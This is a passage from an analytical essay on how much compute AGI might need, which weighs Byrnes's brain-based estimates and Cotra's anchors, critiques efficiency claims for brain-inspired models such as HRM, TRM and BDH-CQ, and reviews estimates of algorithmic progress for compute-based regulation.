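In June 2024 Byrnes corrected two parts of this argument. A reader had reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, so he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. That much data would not fit in the card's own memory, and reading it all once would take a tenth of a second. He kept his 75% figure because he had already left room for errors of this size.

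The second correction matters more for training. Byrnes had not clearly separated the information a brain ends up using from the capacity it needs while learning. A learner may have to track a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them false, until evidence favours a few. Similarly, AI developers get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

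Jacob Cannell, who has made his own forecasts from brain-based estimates, thinks that training an AGI would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory, even if one GPU could do the arithmetic. As Byrnes understands the objection, storing knowledge in fewer bytes means the computer has to do more work each time it uses that knowledge.

One reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* calculated that a model with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 100 RTX 4090s just to run, because of the time spent reading memory. Another reader, an engineer who works on AI chips, estimated 68 terabytes of synapse strengths and a need for 960 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips, costing $24 million. The engineer estimated that about 48 chips would have been enough for the arithmetic alone.

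Byrnes replies that the brain's bulky storage doesn't seem to save it any computation. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a piece of text and learn from it. The language areas of the cortex, running at a tenth of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds it might take to think a thought. On these figures, GPT-3 does the same amount of thinking with a tenth of the computation. He also points out that existing models for language, vision and movement take up a tiny fraction of 68 terabytes.

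The first reader answered that the two are about equal given the uncertainty, and that the brain learns language from perhaps 100 times less text. This is a serious problem for training an AGI on one card. The spare capacity may be what lets the brain learn so much from so little, and learning from little experience is the reason brain-like training would take little compute. A compressed learner might fit on the card but need far more than 20 years of experience. Byrnes calls this argument coherent but thinks it is mostly wrong, since he attributes human ability to other features of the brain's algorithm.

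His own estimate has changed a lot. In 2021 he thought 400 chips like those used to train DeepMind's *StarCraft* player AlphaStar would provide roughly the right amount of both arithmetic and memory. Even Cannell's 1,000 GPUs would be a small cluster by GPT-4's standards, though much larger than a gaming PC. A training run on that many GPUs could use very few FLOP in total and still be visible to an inspector who counts chips.

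### From running to training

Training a neural network usually takes far more computation than using it once. An image classifier that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and needed about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. The gap seems much smaller for people. Becoming a competent engineer by age 20 takes about 20 years of brain activity, only 20 times as much as the next year of work.

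Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested that for AI the same ratio might be "several hundred million". An AGI running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, so training it takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP with a ratio of 20 and about 10³⁰ FLOP with a ratio of 300 million. The larger figure is some 50,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

Byrnes says he has no great explanation for the difference, except that different algorithms are different. Carl Shulman, another researcher, has argued that evolution had no way to train the brain properly, because a brain of that size might learn best over millions of years and animals die long before then. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. Even if Shulman is right, a human lifetime is enough to produce human ability, and longer training would produce something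 better.

The calculation for one lifetime uses twenty years, or 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain running at an estimated 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would perform 6.3 × 10²² FLOP in total. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates of the brain's speed. It assumes that every chip runs at its peak speed and never waits for memory.

| Brain's computation, FLOP per second | Where the figure comes from | FLOP in 20 years | One RTX 4090 | Ten H100s |
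|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's range; Dalrymple | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 24,000 years | 200 years |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" enough | 6.3 × 10²³ | 240 years | 2 years |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes's upper bound | 6.3 × 10²² | 24 years | 74 days |
| 10¹³ | Byrnes's preferred synapse count and firing rate | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 2.4 years | 7 days |
| 10¹² | Byrnes's upper bound, divided by 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 88 days | 18 hours |

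Real training runs don't reach peak speed. At the 30% of peak that Sastry and colleagues assume, the 24 years become 80 and the 88 days become about ten months.

The top row is about three times GPT-4's training compute, and the bottom row is about 30,000 times less than GPT-4's. Carlsmith's range alone therefore covers everything from a frontier training run to one a small company could pay for. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is more than any of the last three rows. If any of those rows is right, developers have had enough compute for AGI since 2020 at the latest and have lacked only the algorithm.

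Byrnes guesses that training AGI would take a thousand times less compute than training language models did in 2022. A note in *Foom & Doom 1* shows that he has GPT-4 in mind, so his guess comes to 2 × 10²² FLOP, or ten H100s running for about eleven weeks at a realistic speed. That total falls between the rows for 10¹³ and 10¹⁴, so it agrees with his estimates of the brain's compute.

Byrnes's claim about a single gaming card is harder to reconcile with his other figures. He writes in another note that training on one consumer GPU might take "many months", but 2 × 10²² FLOP would take an RTX 4090 nearly eight years at full speed and about 25 years at a realistic speed. Finishing in many months would require a total at least several times lower, and more than ten times lower at realistic speeds. He can reach that total only by using some of the saving that he hasn't justified. But he adds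 in the same note that he actually expects researchers to use "ten H100s or whatever", and on that equipment his figures agree to within a factor of ten or so. The gaming card is best read as an illustration of how small he thinks the job is.

Byrnes also expects a full training run to take a couple of weeks, about 500 times shorter than the 20 years of experience it would have to cover. He assumes a speed-up of at least 100 times, partly from faster hardware and partly because people waste a lot of time that a machine needn't. The rest would come from copies that learn different things at once and then pool what they have learned. Nobody knows how well a brain-like learner could do this, and Byrnes accepts that some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced mathematics.

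He doubts that the ratio of training compute to running compute matters much for policy. If training were expensive but running were cheap, he expects somebody would eventually leak a trained AGI, and many people could afford to modify it. Expensive training would still make a large practical difference for a while, because officials would have only a few big training runs to watch and developers could try to prevent leaks.

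### Higher estimates

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his work in a 2020 draft report that forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She considered several ways to estimate the training compute it would need, which she called anchors. As Byrnes describes it in *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*, her lifetime anchor starts with 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years, or 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied by an inefficiency factor centred on 1,000, which gives 10²⁷ FLOP, or 50 times GPT-4's training compute.

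Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, partly because it didn't fit the amounts of data and compute that neural networks needed. She also noted that 10²⁴ FLOP cost only about $10 million in 2019, so if that were enough, somebody could already have built transformative AI. The inefficiency factor came partly from comparisons in which machines usually use more energy than living things for the same work.

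Byrnes rejects the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith had already translated the brain's activity into operations on a computer chip, so Byrnes thinks that adding a penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. He guesses that the factor should be far below 1, because a computer needn't simulate the brain to match its abilities, just as a laptop needn't simulate a calculator to do arithmetic. He says nobody had built such a system because nobody had discovered the algorithm it would run.

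This reply works only if the brain's algorithm is very different from a neural network. Byrnes says he assumed this in the 2021 post, and also assumed that people will find the algorithm and be able to understand it. Even then, he called it only "plausible", meaning a chance of more than about 25%, that training would cost less than $10 million.

Cotra's evolution anchor is the highest. It is based on the total computation that nervous systems have done over animal evolution, on the assumption that developers might not understand intelligence well enough to design it and might have to repeat evolution's search to find a mind like ours.

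In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Scott Alexander praised the report for expecting that more compute would keep making AI better. But he wrote that its forecast, centred on the 2050s, "no longer seems plausible". He says most people in the debate now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that the later dates come mainly from those who think the current kind of AI will fail. These earlier dates make the report's highest anchors less believable, but they are weak evidence about the lowest ones, because the forecast could also have been too late if it underestimated how quickly spending would grow or how quickly chips or algorithms would improve.

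### What evolution had already learned

Even someone who rejects the evolution anchor may think that counting only 20 years of learning is too little, because a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection. If much of what makes people intelligent is already in the genome, a model trained from random settings has more to learn than a child does.

Byrnes has two main answers. First, the genome is fairly small, so whatever it contributes to intelligence has to be compact. Second, little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet humans with the same brains as their ancestors on the savannah later invented farming, computers and rockets, so evolution can't have stored knowledge about rockets. He accepts that evolution tuned some things, such as how the parts of the cortex connect and how fast they learn, but believes a small team of programmers could find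 good values by trial and error.

Evolution may also have shaped what the cortex learns. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the idea that the brain has many specialised cost functions, or measures of error and success, that train different parts of the cortex to learn what an animal needs. This fits Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers it. These cost functions need not take much compute during training, but a developer would have to find ones that work.

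The search could take more compute than the final run. At 6.3 × 10²² FLOP per attempt, about 320 full-length attempts would use as much compute as training GPT-4 did. In 2021, Byrnes expected one or two full-length attempts to be enough, after a great many small experiments. He believes OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, using settings it had worked out on smaller models. This was possible because the behaviour of small language models predicts that of large ones quite well. Nobody yet knows whether the same is true of a brain-like learner, which might show nothing interesting until it has had the equivalent of several years of experience.

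### A proof that the algorithm exists

The brain proves that an efficient algorithm for general intelligence exists, but even a short algorithm can take a very long time to discover. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of what the cortex's layers do, and *Foom & Doom 1* concedes that these contradict one another and have led only to unimpressive toy simulations after decades of work and billions of dollars.

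Byrnes thinks some simple ideas go unnoticed for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases, though he agrees that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof may be short. These examples don't help predict when a simple answer will be found. Byrnes says nobody knows, though his own estimate is 5 to 25 years from 2025.

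Researchers may also find a less efficient algorithm first. Byrnes lists this as the most likely reason his estimate of the compute needed to run an AGI would be wrong. Researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient, make up for it with brute force, and reach AGI on very large computers years before they discover the more efficient method. Brain-like efficiency would still be possible, but governments could infer little from it about the first systems they had to deal with.

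One reader who replied to *Foom & Doom 1* thinks AI will spend a good while needing about 1,000 times more compute than a human lifetime to match top experts. Using Byrnes's upper bound, that would be 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about three times GPT-4's training compute. Byrnes thinks this stage would be short because once researchers understood the brain's method in outline, they could look up the missing details in some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. The reader considers that possible but unlikely. So far, neuroscientists have had the papers without the outline, and nobody has tested how quickly researchers with both could fill in the details.

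## What alternative architectures have achieved per unit of compute

Existing systems give more direct evidence of what a good algorithm could do than estimates of the brain's computation. Several brain-inspired designs have beaten much larger language models on particular tests, and the announcements often describe them as ten or a hundred times more efficient. If savings of that size extended to general ability, it would look much more likely that AGI could be built with far less compute.

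Four questions help to show what such a result means:

- Is the task general or narrow? A pocket calculator does long division on almost no compute, but nobody takes it for a step towards AGI.
- Was the baseline equally tuned? A new design often looks good because its inventors spent months improving it and an afternoon on the system they compared it with.
- Does the saving concern training, running, or only data? A model that is cheap to run may still need a training run that regulators can see.
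- Does the saving persist at larger scale? Many methods help a small network and do nothing for a big one.

### Two small puzzle solvers

The best-known result comes from Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, HRM, that borrows the idea that different parts of the brain work at different speeds. A fast module takes several steps on the details of a problem, then a slow module updates the overall plan, and the fast one starts again from there. After a few of these cycles, HRM produces a draft answer and either stops or repeats the process. This repeated drafting, called the outer loop, can run up to 16 times.

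HRM has 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle, without reading any text. Its most impressive score was on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the visual puzzle test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. HRM solved 40.3% of the public puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both of which are far larger models.

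ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, then examined HRM. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on 100 hidden puzzles and calls this impressive for such a small model. HRM scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The more useful experiments in the examination tested which component was responsible for HRM's score. When the researchers replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the training process unchanged, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it and HRM was using more computation. The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one draft to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. The loop helped mostly during training, since a network trained with many drafts gave much better answers even when it could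 make only one.

This is a clear case of an unequal baseline. The small network that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison had scored 21%, which made the brain-inspired HRM look nearly twice as good, but a transformer could achieve most of that advantage too. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compares five architectures over 16 steps of refinement. HRM and two kinds of looped transformer moved steadily closer to the right solution, while a plain transformer and an older type of network made no progress from step to step.

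HRM also learns less about puzzles in general than its score suggests. When it answers, it receives one grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, without the puzzle's worked examples, so it must have learned during training what to do for that label. Developers therefore have to train it on the worked examples of the puzzles they will test it on. This is legitimate because the test answers stay hidden, but HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose label is new to it. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of HRM's ability came from fitting the puzzles it was tested on.

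Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design further. Her Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, has one network with two layers and about 7 million parameters. It holds a current answer and a block of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats. She dropped the biological reasoning altogether, and the results improved:

| Test | HRM, 27 million parameters | TRM, 5–7 million parameters |
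|---|---|---|
| Extreme Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Hard mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 5.0% | 7.8% |

No single version of TRM achieved all four scores. The best Sudoku version leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that relates each position to the others. A version without attention scored zero on the mazes. The version with attention did well on the mazes but scored only 74.7% on Sudoku. A person had to choose the right network for each kind of puzzle, whereas a general system would need to make that choice itself.

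TRM also got worse when it got bigger. Doubling the layers, with fewer repetitions to keep the computation about equal, cut its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise the small training set, though she says she has no theory to back this up. More data might solve the problem, but spending more on a larger network would not by itself have improved TRM's results on these puzzles.

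Training a tiny network can take more compute than its size suggests. TRM reuses its few parameters repeatedly, and training it for ARC-AGI took four H100 chips about three days. At 30% of peak speed, that would be 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, although such a small network may use less of the chips' capacity. This is very little compute by the standards of frontier AI, but a lot for a program that solves coloured-grid puzzles.

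### The gap on ARC-AGI-2

*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that HRM's 5% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles was the leading result for an open-source approach when HRM appeared. Jolicoeur-Martineau's claim that TRM beat most language models was fair at the time, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 4.9%, but language models have improved enormously since then.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Where the score comes from |
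|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2% | ARC Prize, hidden puzzles |
| TRM | 7.8% | Jolicoeur-Martineau, public puzzles |
| Best entry in the 2025 contest | 24% | ARC Prize, hidden puzzles |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | ARC Prize leaderboard |
| Search system built on GPT-5.2 | 72.9% | ARC Prize, hidden puzzles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | ARC Prize, July 2026 |

The costs per puzzle also differ widely. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that the search system cost $38.99 and GPT-5.2 Pro cost $15.72. HRM cost $1.68 but scored only 2%, while ARC Prize reports that the winning contest entry scored 24% for $0.20.

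These numbers show that the small systems' lead was brief, but not that language models use compute more efficiently, because language model developers spent vastly more on training. A puzzle solver that beats general models for a few months, while those models are still bad at puzzles, is weak evidence that general ability can be reached with less compute. A small system that kept improving as its developers gave it more compute would be stronger evidence, but neither HRM nor TRM has done that on ARC-AGI.

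### "Up to 11 times cheaper"

In August 2026 Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that BDH-CQ, a model from the company Pathway, cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. The claim comes from the paper *BDH-CQ*, by Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026). The model has 150 million parameters and belongs to a family that Pathway describes as inspired by the brain without imitating it.

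Reasoning language models usually write out their intermediate steps as text, and computing each word takes time and money. BDH-CQ reasons in lists of numbers that it never turns into words. It reads a puzzle's examples one at a time and updates a memory after each. It then works on the new grid through repeated internal steps and produces only the final answer. Unlike HRM, it can attempt a puzzle it has never seen without further training.

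BDH-CQ solved 29.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Each puzzle took 0.85 seconds on an Nvidia H200 chip, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on its low setting, scored 34.2% at $0.04 per puzzle, 57 times the cost of BDH-CQ. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, which reduced the ratio to 11.

That sudden fall shows the problem with comparing the rental cost of a chip to the price OpenAI charges customers, which can change without any change in the model's computation. The two systems also don't perform equally well, so the ratio is not a compute-equivalent gain even for running the models. Elsewhere in the paper, Engdahl and colleagues put the cost of the standard setting, which also solved 118 of the 400 puzzles, at $0.00265 per puzzle. At that cost, BDH-CQ would be only three times cheaper than Luna after the price cut.

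The score is probably sound. Evaluators from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced it without access to the model's parameters. The paper calls their audit independent, though they are also its co-authors. A test on hidden puzzles would be more convincing, since HRM's score fell nine points when ARC Prize tested it that way.

BDH-CQ works in a narrow field, whereas Luna, which was tested on the same tasks, is a general language model. Even within that field, BDH-CQ's abilities are uneven. It made no errors when extending lines over longer distances, or copying shapes to more places, than its examples showed. It sorted five coloured bars by length well, but with eight bars it got only 1 of 24 grids right. It learned to swap two colours in 26 of 72 cases, but never to swap them and move the shape at the same time.

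All the published savings are in running a trained model. Pathway keeps its training recipe secret and gives no figure for training compute. This makes a comparison with HRM especially misleading, because HRM's cost of $1.48 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 includes training it on the puzzles, while BDH-CQ's cost leaves training out. BDH-CQ appears to be about 2,000 times cheaper partly because of this difference.

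Engdahl and colleagues say that early experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters show "Transformer-like scaling laws", but they publish no measurements from them. If they are right, the design would keep working at frontier size, which few alternatives can claim. But a model that improves with compute at the same rate as a transformer stays ahead by a constant factor at best, and Pathway hasn't said what that factor is for training.

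### Language models

Saving compute on language tasks would matter more, because language models already do a wide range of tasks. In May 2026 Sapient published a version of HRM that reads and writes text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*HRM-Text*, 2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 16 H100 chips for 46 hours, at a cost of about $1,500. Training used 10²¹ FLOP, 20,000 times less than GPT-4's training.

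HRM-Text scored 60.7% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, and 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Wang and colleagues found it competitive with open models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, though it used 96 to 432 times less training compute. A saving of that size would matter a lot to anyone who sets compute thresholds.

Most of HRM-Text's advantage disappears when the baseline is trained the same way. HRM-Text differs from those open models in three ways. It trains only on question-answer pairs, whereas most models start with huge amounts of ordinary text. It learns to predict only the answers, not the questions, and it uses the HRM design instead of a standard transformer. The first two changes would work with any architecture.

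Wang and colleagues measured the effects separately, to their credit. All the versions below used the same kind of data and about 10²¹ FLOP:

| Network with 1 billion parameters | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts questions and answers | 40.6% | 48.4% | 35.4% |
| Transformer that predicts answers only, reading the whole question at once | 53.2% | 75.1% | 48.4% |
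| HRM trained the same way | 60.7% | 84.5% | 56.2% |

The better training method accounts for over 60% of the total improvement on each test, and the new architecture accounts for the rest.

In the paper's other results, the strongest standard baseline was a 3-billion-parameter transformer trained with 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A smaller HRM, with 0.6 billion parameters, used less than half as much compute (0.5 × 10²¹ FLOP), yet beat the transformer on three of five tests and was slightly behind on the other two. The compute-equivalent gain from the architecture is therefore roughly 2. Barnett's estimates of ordinary algorithmic progress are all higher, at a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

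The much larger multiples come from comparing models with different purposes. The open models were trained on trillions of words on every subject, while HRM-Text was trained to answer questions of roughly the kind that appear in the tests. It did relatively worse on factual knowledge, which Wang and colleagues accept depends more on size and breadth of data. Some of its training data consists of worked answers written by larger AI models. The 10²¹ FLOP doesn't include the compute that went into those models, and a developer without access to their output would need another source of worked answers.

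The saving also has a drawback when people use the model. HRM-Text passes each piece of text through its network several times, so it does about four times as much computation per word as a standard transformer of the same size. A transformer with three times the parameters would need nearly as much computation to run.

Nobody has published results for HRM-Text above 1 billion parameters. The original design became unstable when Sapient first adapted it to language, and the company had to change how the network keeps its internal numbers in range. TRM, which had beaten HRM on every puzzle test, was unstable at 1 billion parameters and scored 67.6% on GSM8K, compared with 84.5% for HRM. This ranking reversed when the task and the size changed, so results on small puzzles are a poor guide to which architecture would work at scale.

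SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a much larger brain-inspired language model. *SpikingBrain Technical Report* (Pan et al., 2025) describes versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, trained on hundreds of chips from the Chinese company MetaX. The design replaces most of the transformer's attention with a kind that needs less compute, so compute no longer grows with the square of a document's length. It also turns the network's internal signals into spikes, like those of neurons, and about 69% of the possible signals are zero.

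The smaller model began replying to a text of 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) more than 100 times faster than a standard transformer. This speedup applies to running the model on extremely long texts and would be much smaller for an ordinary question. The spikes would mainly save energy on specialised hardware, since ordinary chips gain little from skipping scattered zeros.

SpikingBrain's developers converted an existing transformer, Alibaba's Qwen. They used about 150 billion training tokens, where comparable models use trillions, and reached similar scores. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, converting the 7-billion-parameter model took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training the original Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens would have taken about 8 × 10²³, over 100 times more. The conversion is useful to somebody who already has a trained model, but it shows little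 about how to make one with less compute. The project's more important result for governance may be that large-scale training ran stably for weeks on non-Nvidia chips.

### The fly's brain

According to a claim linked to the start-up Flourish, a network modelled on a fly's brain is ten times more efficient than a transformer. No published paper appears to report this in those words. The closest match is *Biological Processing Units* (2025), in which Yu, Qin and colleagues built a network from the complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly larva's brain. The network has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections, and the researchers kept the connections fixed.

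The fly network recognised handwritten digits with 98% accuracy, which simple methods have managed for decades. On a harder set of small photographs it got 58%, beating conventional networks of the same size. The factor of ten comes from chess, where a version combined with another type of neural network chose the right move 60% of the time after training on 10,000 games. The abstract describes this as "nearly 10x better than any size transformer".

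If this is the origin of the claim, "ten times" refers to the accuracy of chess moves after a fixed, very small number of games, not to training compute or energy. Transformers are known to do badly with little data, so a test limited to 10,000 games favors almost any competitor. The fly network's best chess score, 91.7%, also depended on a conventional search six moves deep, which adds computation every time it plays.

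Even the contribution of the fly's evolved wiring is uncertain, because any sparse network of that shape might do as well. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) examined this problem with another fruit fly wiring diagram. The real wiring looked better than random wiring in one comparison, but that comparison was weak because both networks started from settings trained for the real wiring, and the random one matched it only in total neurons and connections. A fairer control shuffles the connections while keeping the number each neuron has. Without such controls, a fly-based network that beats a transformer doesn't show that the fly's wiring is the reason.

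### Learning from objects and games

Other brain-inspired systems are harder to compare with language models because they do different tasks. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of the neuroscientist Jeff Hawkins's theory of the cortex, has built a system called Monty. It learns an object by moving a sensor over the surface and recording what the sensor detects at each position. Several modules can do this at once from different places and vote on what the object is.

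In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm and colleagues (2025) tested Monty on 77 household objects such as mugs and tools. It learned new objects quickly without forgetting the old ones, using far less training compute than the vision transformers they compared it with. However, Monty is given the position of its sensor, while a vision transformer has to work from flat images. Naming 77 isolated objects is also far simpler than what people use vision for. Monty's developers say it is at an early stage.

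AXIOM, from the company VERSES, learns to play simple video games. It is built on the assumption that a scene consists of objects that move and collide. When something happens that doesn't fit its current model, it adds a new component, and it occasionally merges similar components. It doesn't use the slow, repeated adjustments by which neural networks learn.

Heins and colleagues (2025) compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, a well-known neural network that builds a model of its surroundings and practises inside that model. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games. AXIOM did better on most of them with a small fraction of the parameters. But AXIOM's developers designed the games, and a world of a few coloured shapes fits its built-in assumptions unusually well. DreamerV3 has no such assumptions, and researchers normally train it for far longer. It has also learned to find diamonds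 in the much more complicated world of Minecraft, and AXIOM has no comparable result.

### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

AXIOM's 10,000 steps, the fly network's 10,000 games and HRM's 1,000 puzzles all measure data. Data efficiency is the most common claim made for alternative architectures, and it appeals to investors. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. The founder of the other startup, Core Automation, wants models that need 100 times less data.

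A method that needs less data doesn't necessarily need less compute. For any learner,

training compute = number of examples × times it studies each example × FLOP each time

A new method can learn from fewer examples and still use a lot of compute, because it may present each example more often and do more computation each time. For TRM's Sudoku training, the developer made 1,000 shuffled versions of each of only 1,000 puzzles and ran 60,000 rounds of training. That is at least 60 million presentations, each with many passes through the network. The training took up to 36 hours on one data-centre chip.

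The brain may make the same trade-off. By early adulthood a person has heard or read perhaps a few hundred million words, about a thousandth of the number GPT-3 trained on. Yet 20 years of brain activity equals about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute by Byrnes's upper bound, or about twice GPT-3's training compute by Carlsmith's estimate of what is probably enough to match the brain. So the brain could be far more efficient than GPT-3 with data but no more efficient with compute. The comparison is rough, because much of the brain's computation is used for seeing and moving, but it shows that one kind of efficiency is weak evidence of the other.

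Learning from less data sometimes saves compute too. If a learner uses the same amount of compute on each example, training it on 100 times less data takes 100 times less compute. HRM-Text used between 100 and 900 times fewer tokens than the models it was compared with, which is the main reason its training took so little compute. The saving holds only as long as the smaller dataset is enough for the task.

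Better data efficiency could increase the demand for compute. A developer who has run out of good text gains little from a bigger training run. If a new method extracted more from each page, that developer would have a reason to buy more chips. Inspectors would then see larger clusters, and rules based on compute would work better for a while.

These results give little support to the claim that a route to AGI using thousands of times less compute is already visible. The best-controlled comparison on a fairly general task found a roughly twofold reduction in compute. That doesn't refute Byrnes, who expects the decisive method to look unimpressive until shortly before it works and wouldn't expect any of these systems to contain it. But a funder can't treat a high score from a small network as a warning that the method has arrived, because several small networks have scored highly without the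 method following. Larger experiments comparing these systems with a well-tuned transformer, using the same data and training method, would be more informative, but for most of these systems nobody has published any.

| System | General or narrow task? | Baseline equally tuned? | What does it save? | Does the saving persist at larger scale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | Narrow: grid puzzles | No; a transformer trained the same way came within about 5 points | Data and parameters | Not shown on puzzles |
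| TRM | Narrow: grid puzzles | Partly; closely compared with HRM, but not with language models | Data and parameters | No; extra layers hurt, and it was unstable at 1 billion parameters |
| BDH-CQ | Narrow: ARC-style puzzles | No; chip rental against a retail price | Running cost | Claimed up to 600 billion parameters, without published measurements |
| HRM-Text | Fairly general: language | Yes against its own transformers; no against open models | Training compute, by a factor of about 2 for the architecture | Unknown above 1 billion parameters |
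| SpikingBrain | General: language | Partly; it began as a trained transformer | Running time on very long texts | Built at up to 76 billion parameters |
| Fly larva network | Narrow: small images and chess | Doubtful; 10,000 games is too few for a transformer | Data | Unknown for larger brains |
| Monty | Narrow: household objects | Doubtful; it receives different information | Training compute and data | Unknown |
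| AXIOM | Narrow: simple games | Doubtful; the games suit its assumptions | Data and parameters | Unknown |

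## Whether efficiency gains depend on large computers

The HRM-Text architecture roughly halved the compute that one small language model needed. Over the years, ordinary research on large neural networks has reduced compute requirements by far more than that. If those reductions were available on computers of any size, small laboratories could match today's frontier a few years later, and AGI that needs little compute might not require a breakthrough. If most of the reductions appear only in very large training runs, ordinary progress is a much smaller threat to compute-based rules.

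### How fast the requirement falls

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, in 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is slightly less than a threefold reduction each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which also comes from a 2024 study.

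Ho has since become less sure of the number. He works at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and reviewed the evidence in its newsletter in 2026. His statistical model had assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, an assumption he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. With updated data, the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

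Later estimates are mostly higher. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured models by their test scores instead of their error in predicting text. Its main method gave an efficiency gain of 6-fold a year, and an alternative gave 20-fold. Comparing individual models directly gave gains from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, though the paper calls that method "quite unreliable". Ho's best guess is 10-fold a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

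The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes some post-training. For each level of capability, the analysis finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fits a straight line to their compute and release dates. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that level. The median rate was 16× per year, and an average weighted by the analyst's judgement was about 60×. The analyst expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

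Each of these lines passes through only a few models, so one unusual model can change the slope a lot. Ho gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, compute requirements would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Taking the median reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

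A more basic objection is that followers often catch up by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Estimates of progress usually count only the small model's compute, as HRM-Text's figure did. The 16 to 60 range is therefore best read as the speed at which followers can reproduce a capability that someone has already developed. It is much weaker evidence of how much compute it would take to reach AGI for the first time. If a cap stopped anyone from training larger models, followers could still learn from the existing ones, but they would have no better ones to copy.

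Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year combines the 2024 study with these later estimates. The range is wide partly because the evidence is poor and partly because the studies measure different things. Ho still thinks a rate of several times a year is believable, since quite different methods all produce rates of that size.

### Gains that grow with compute

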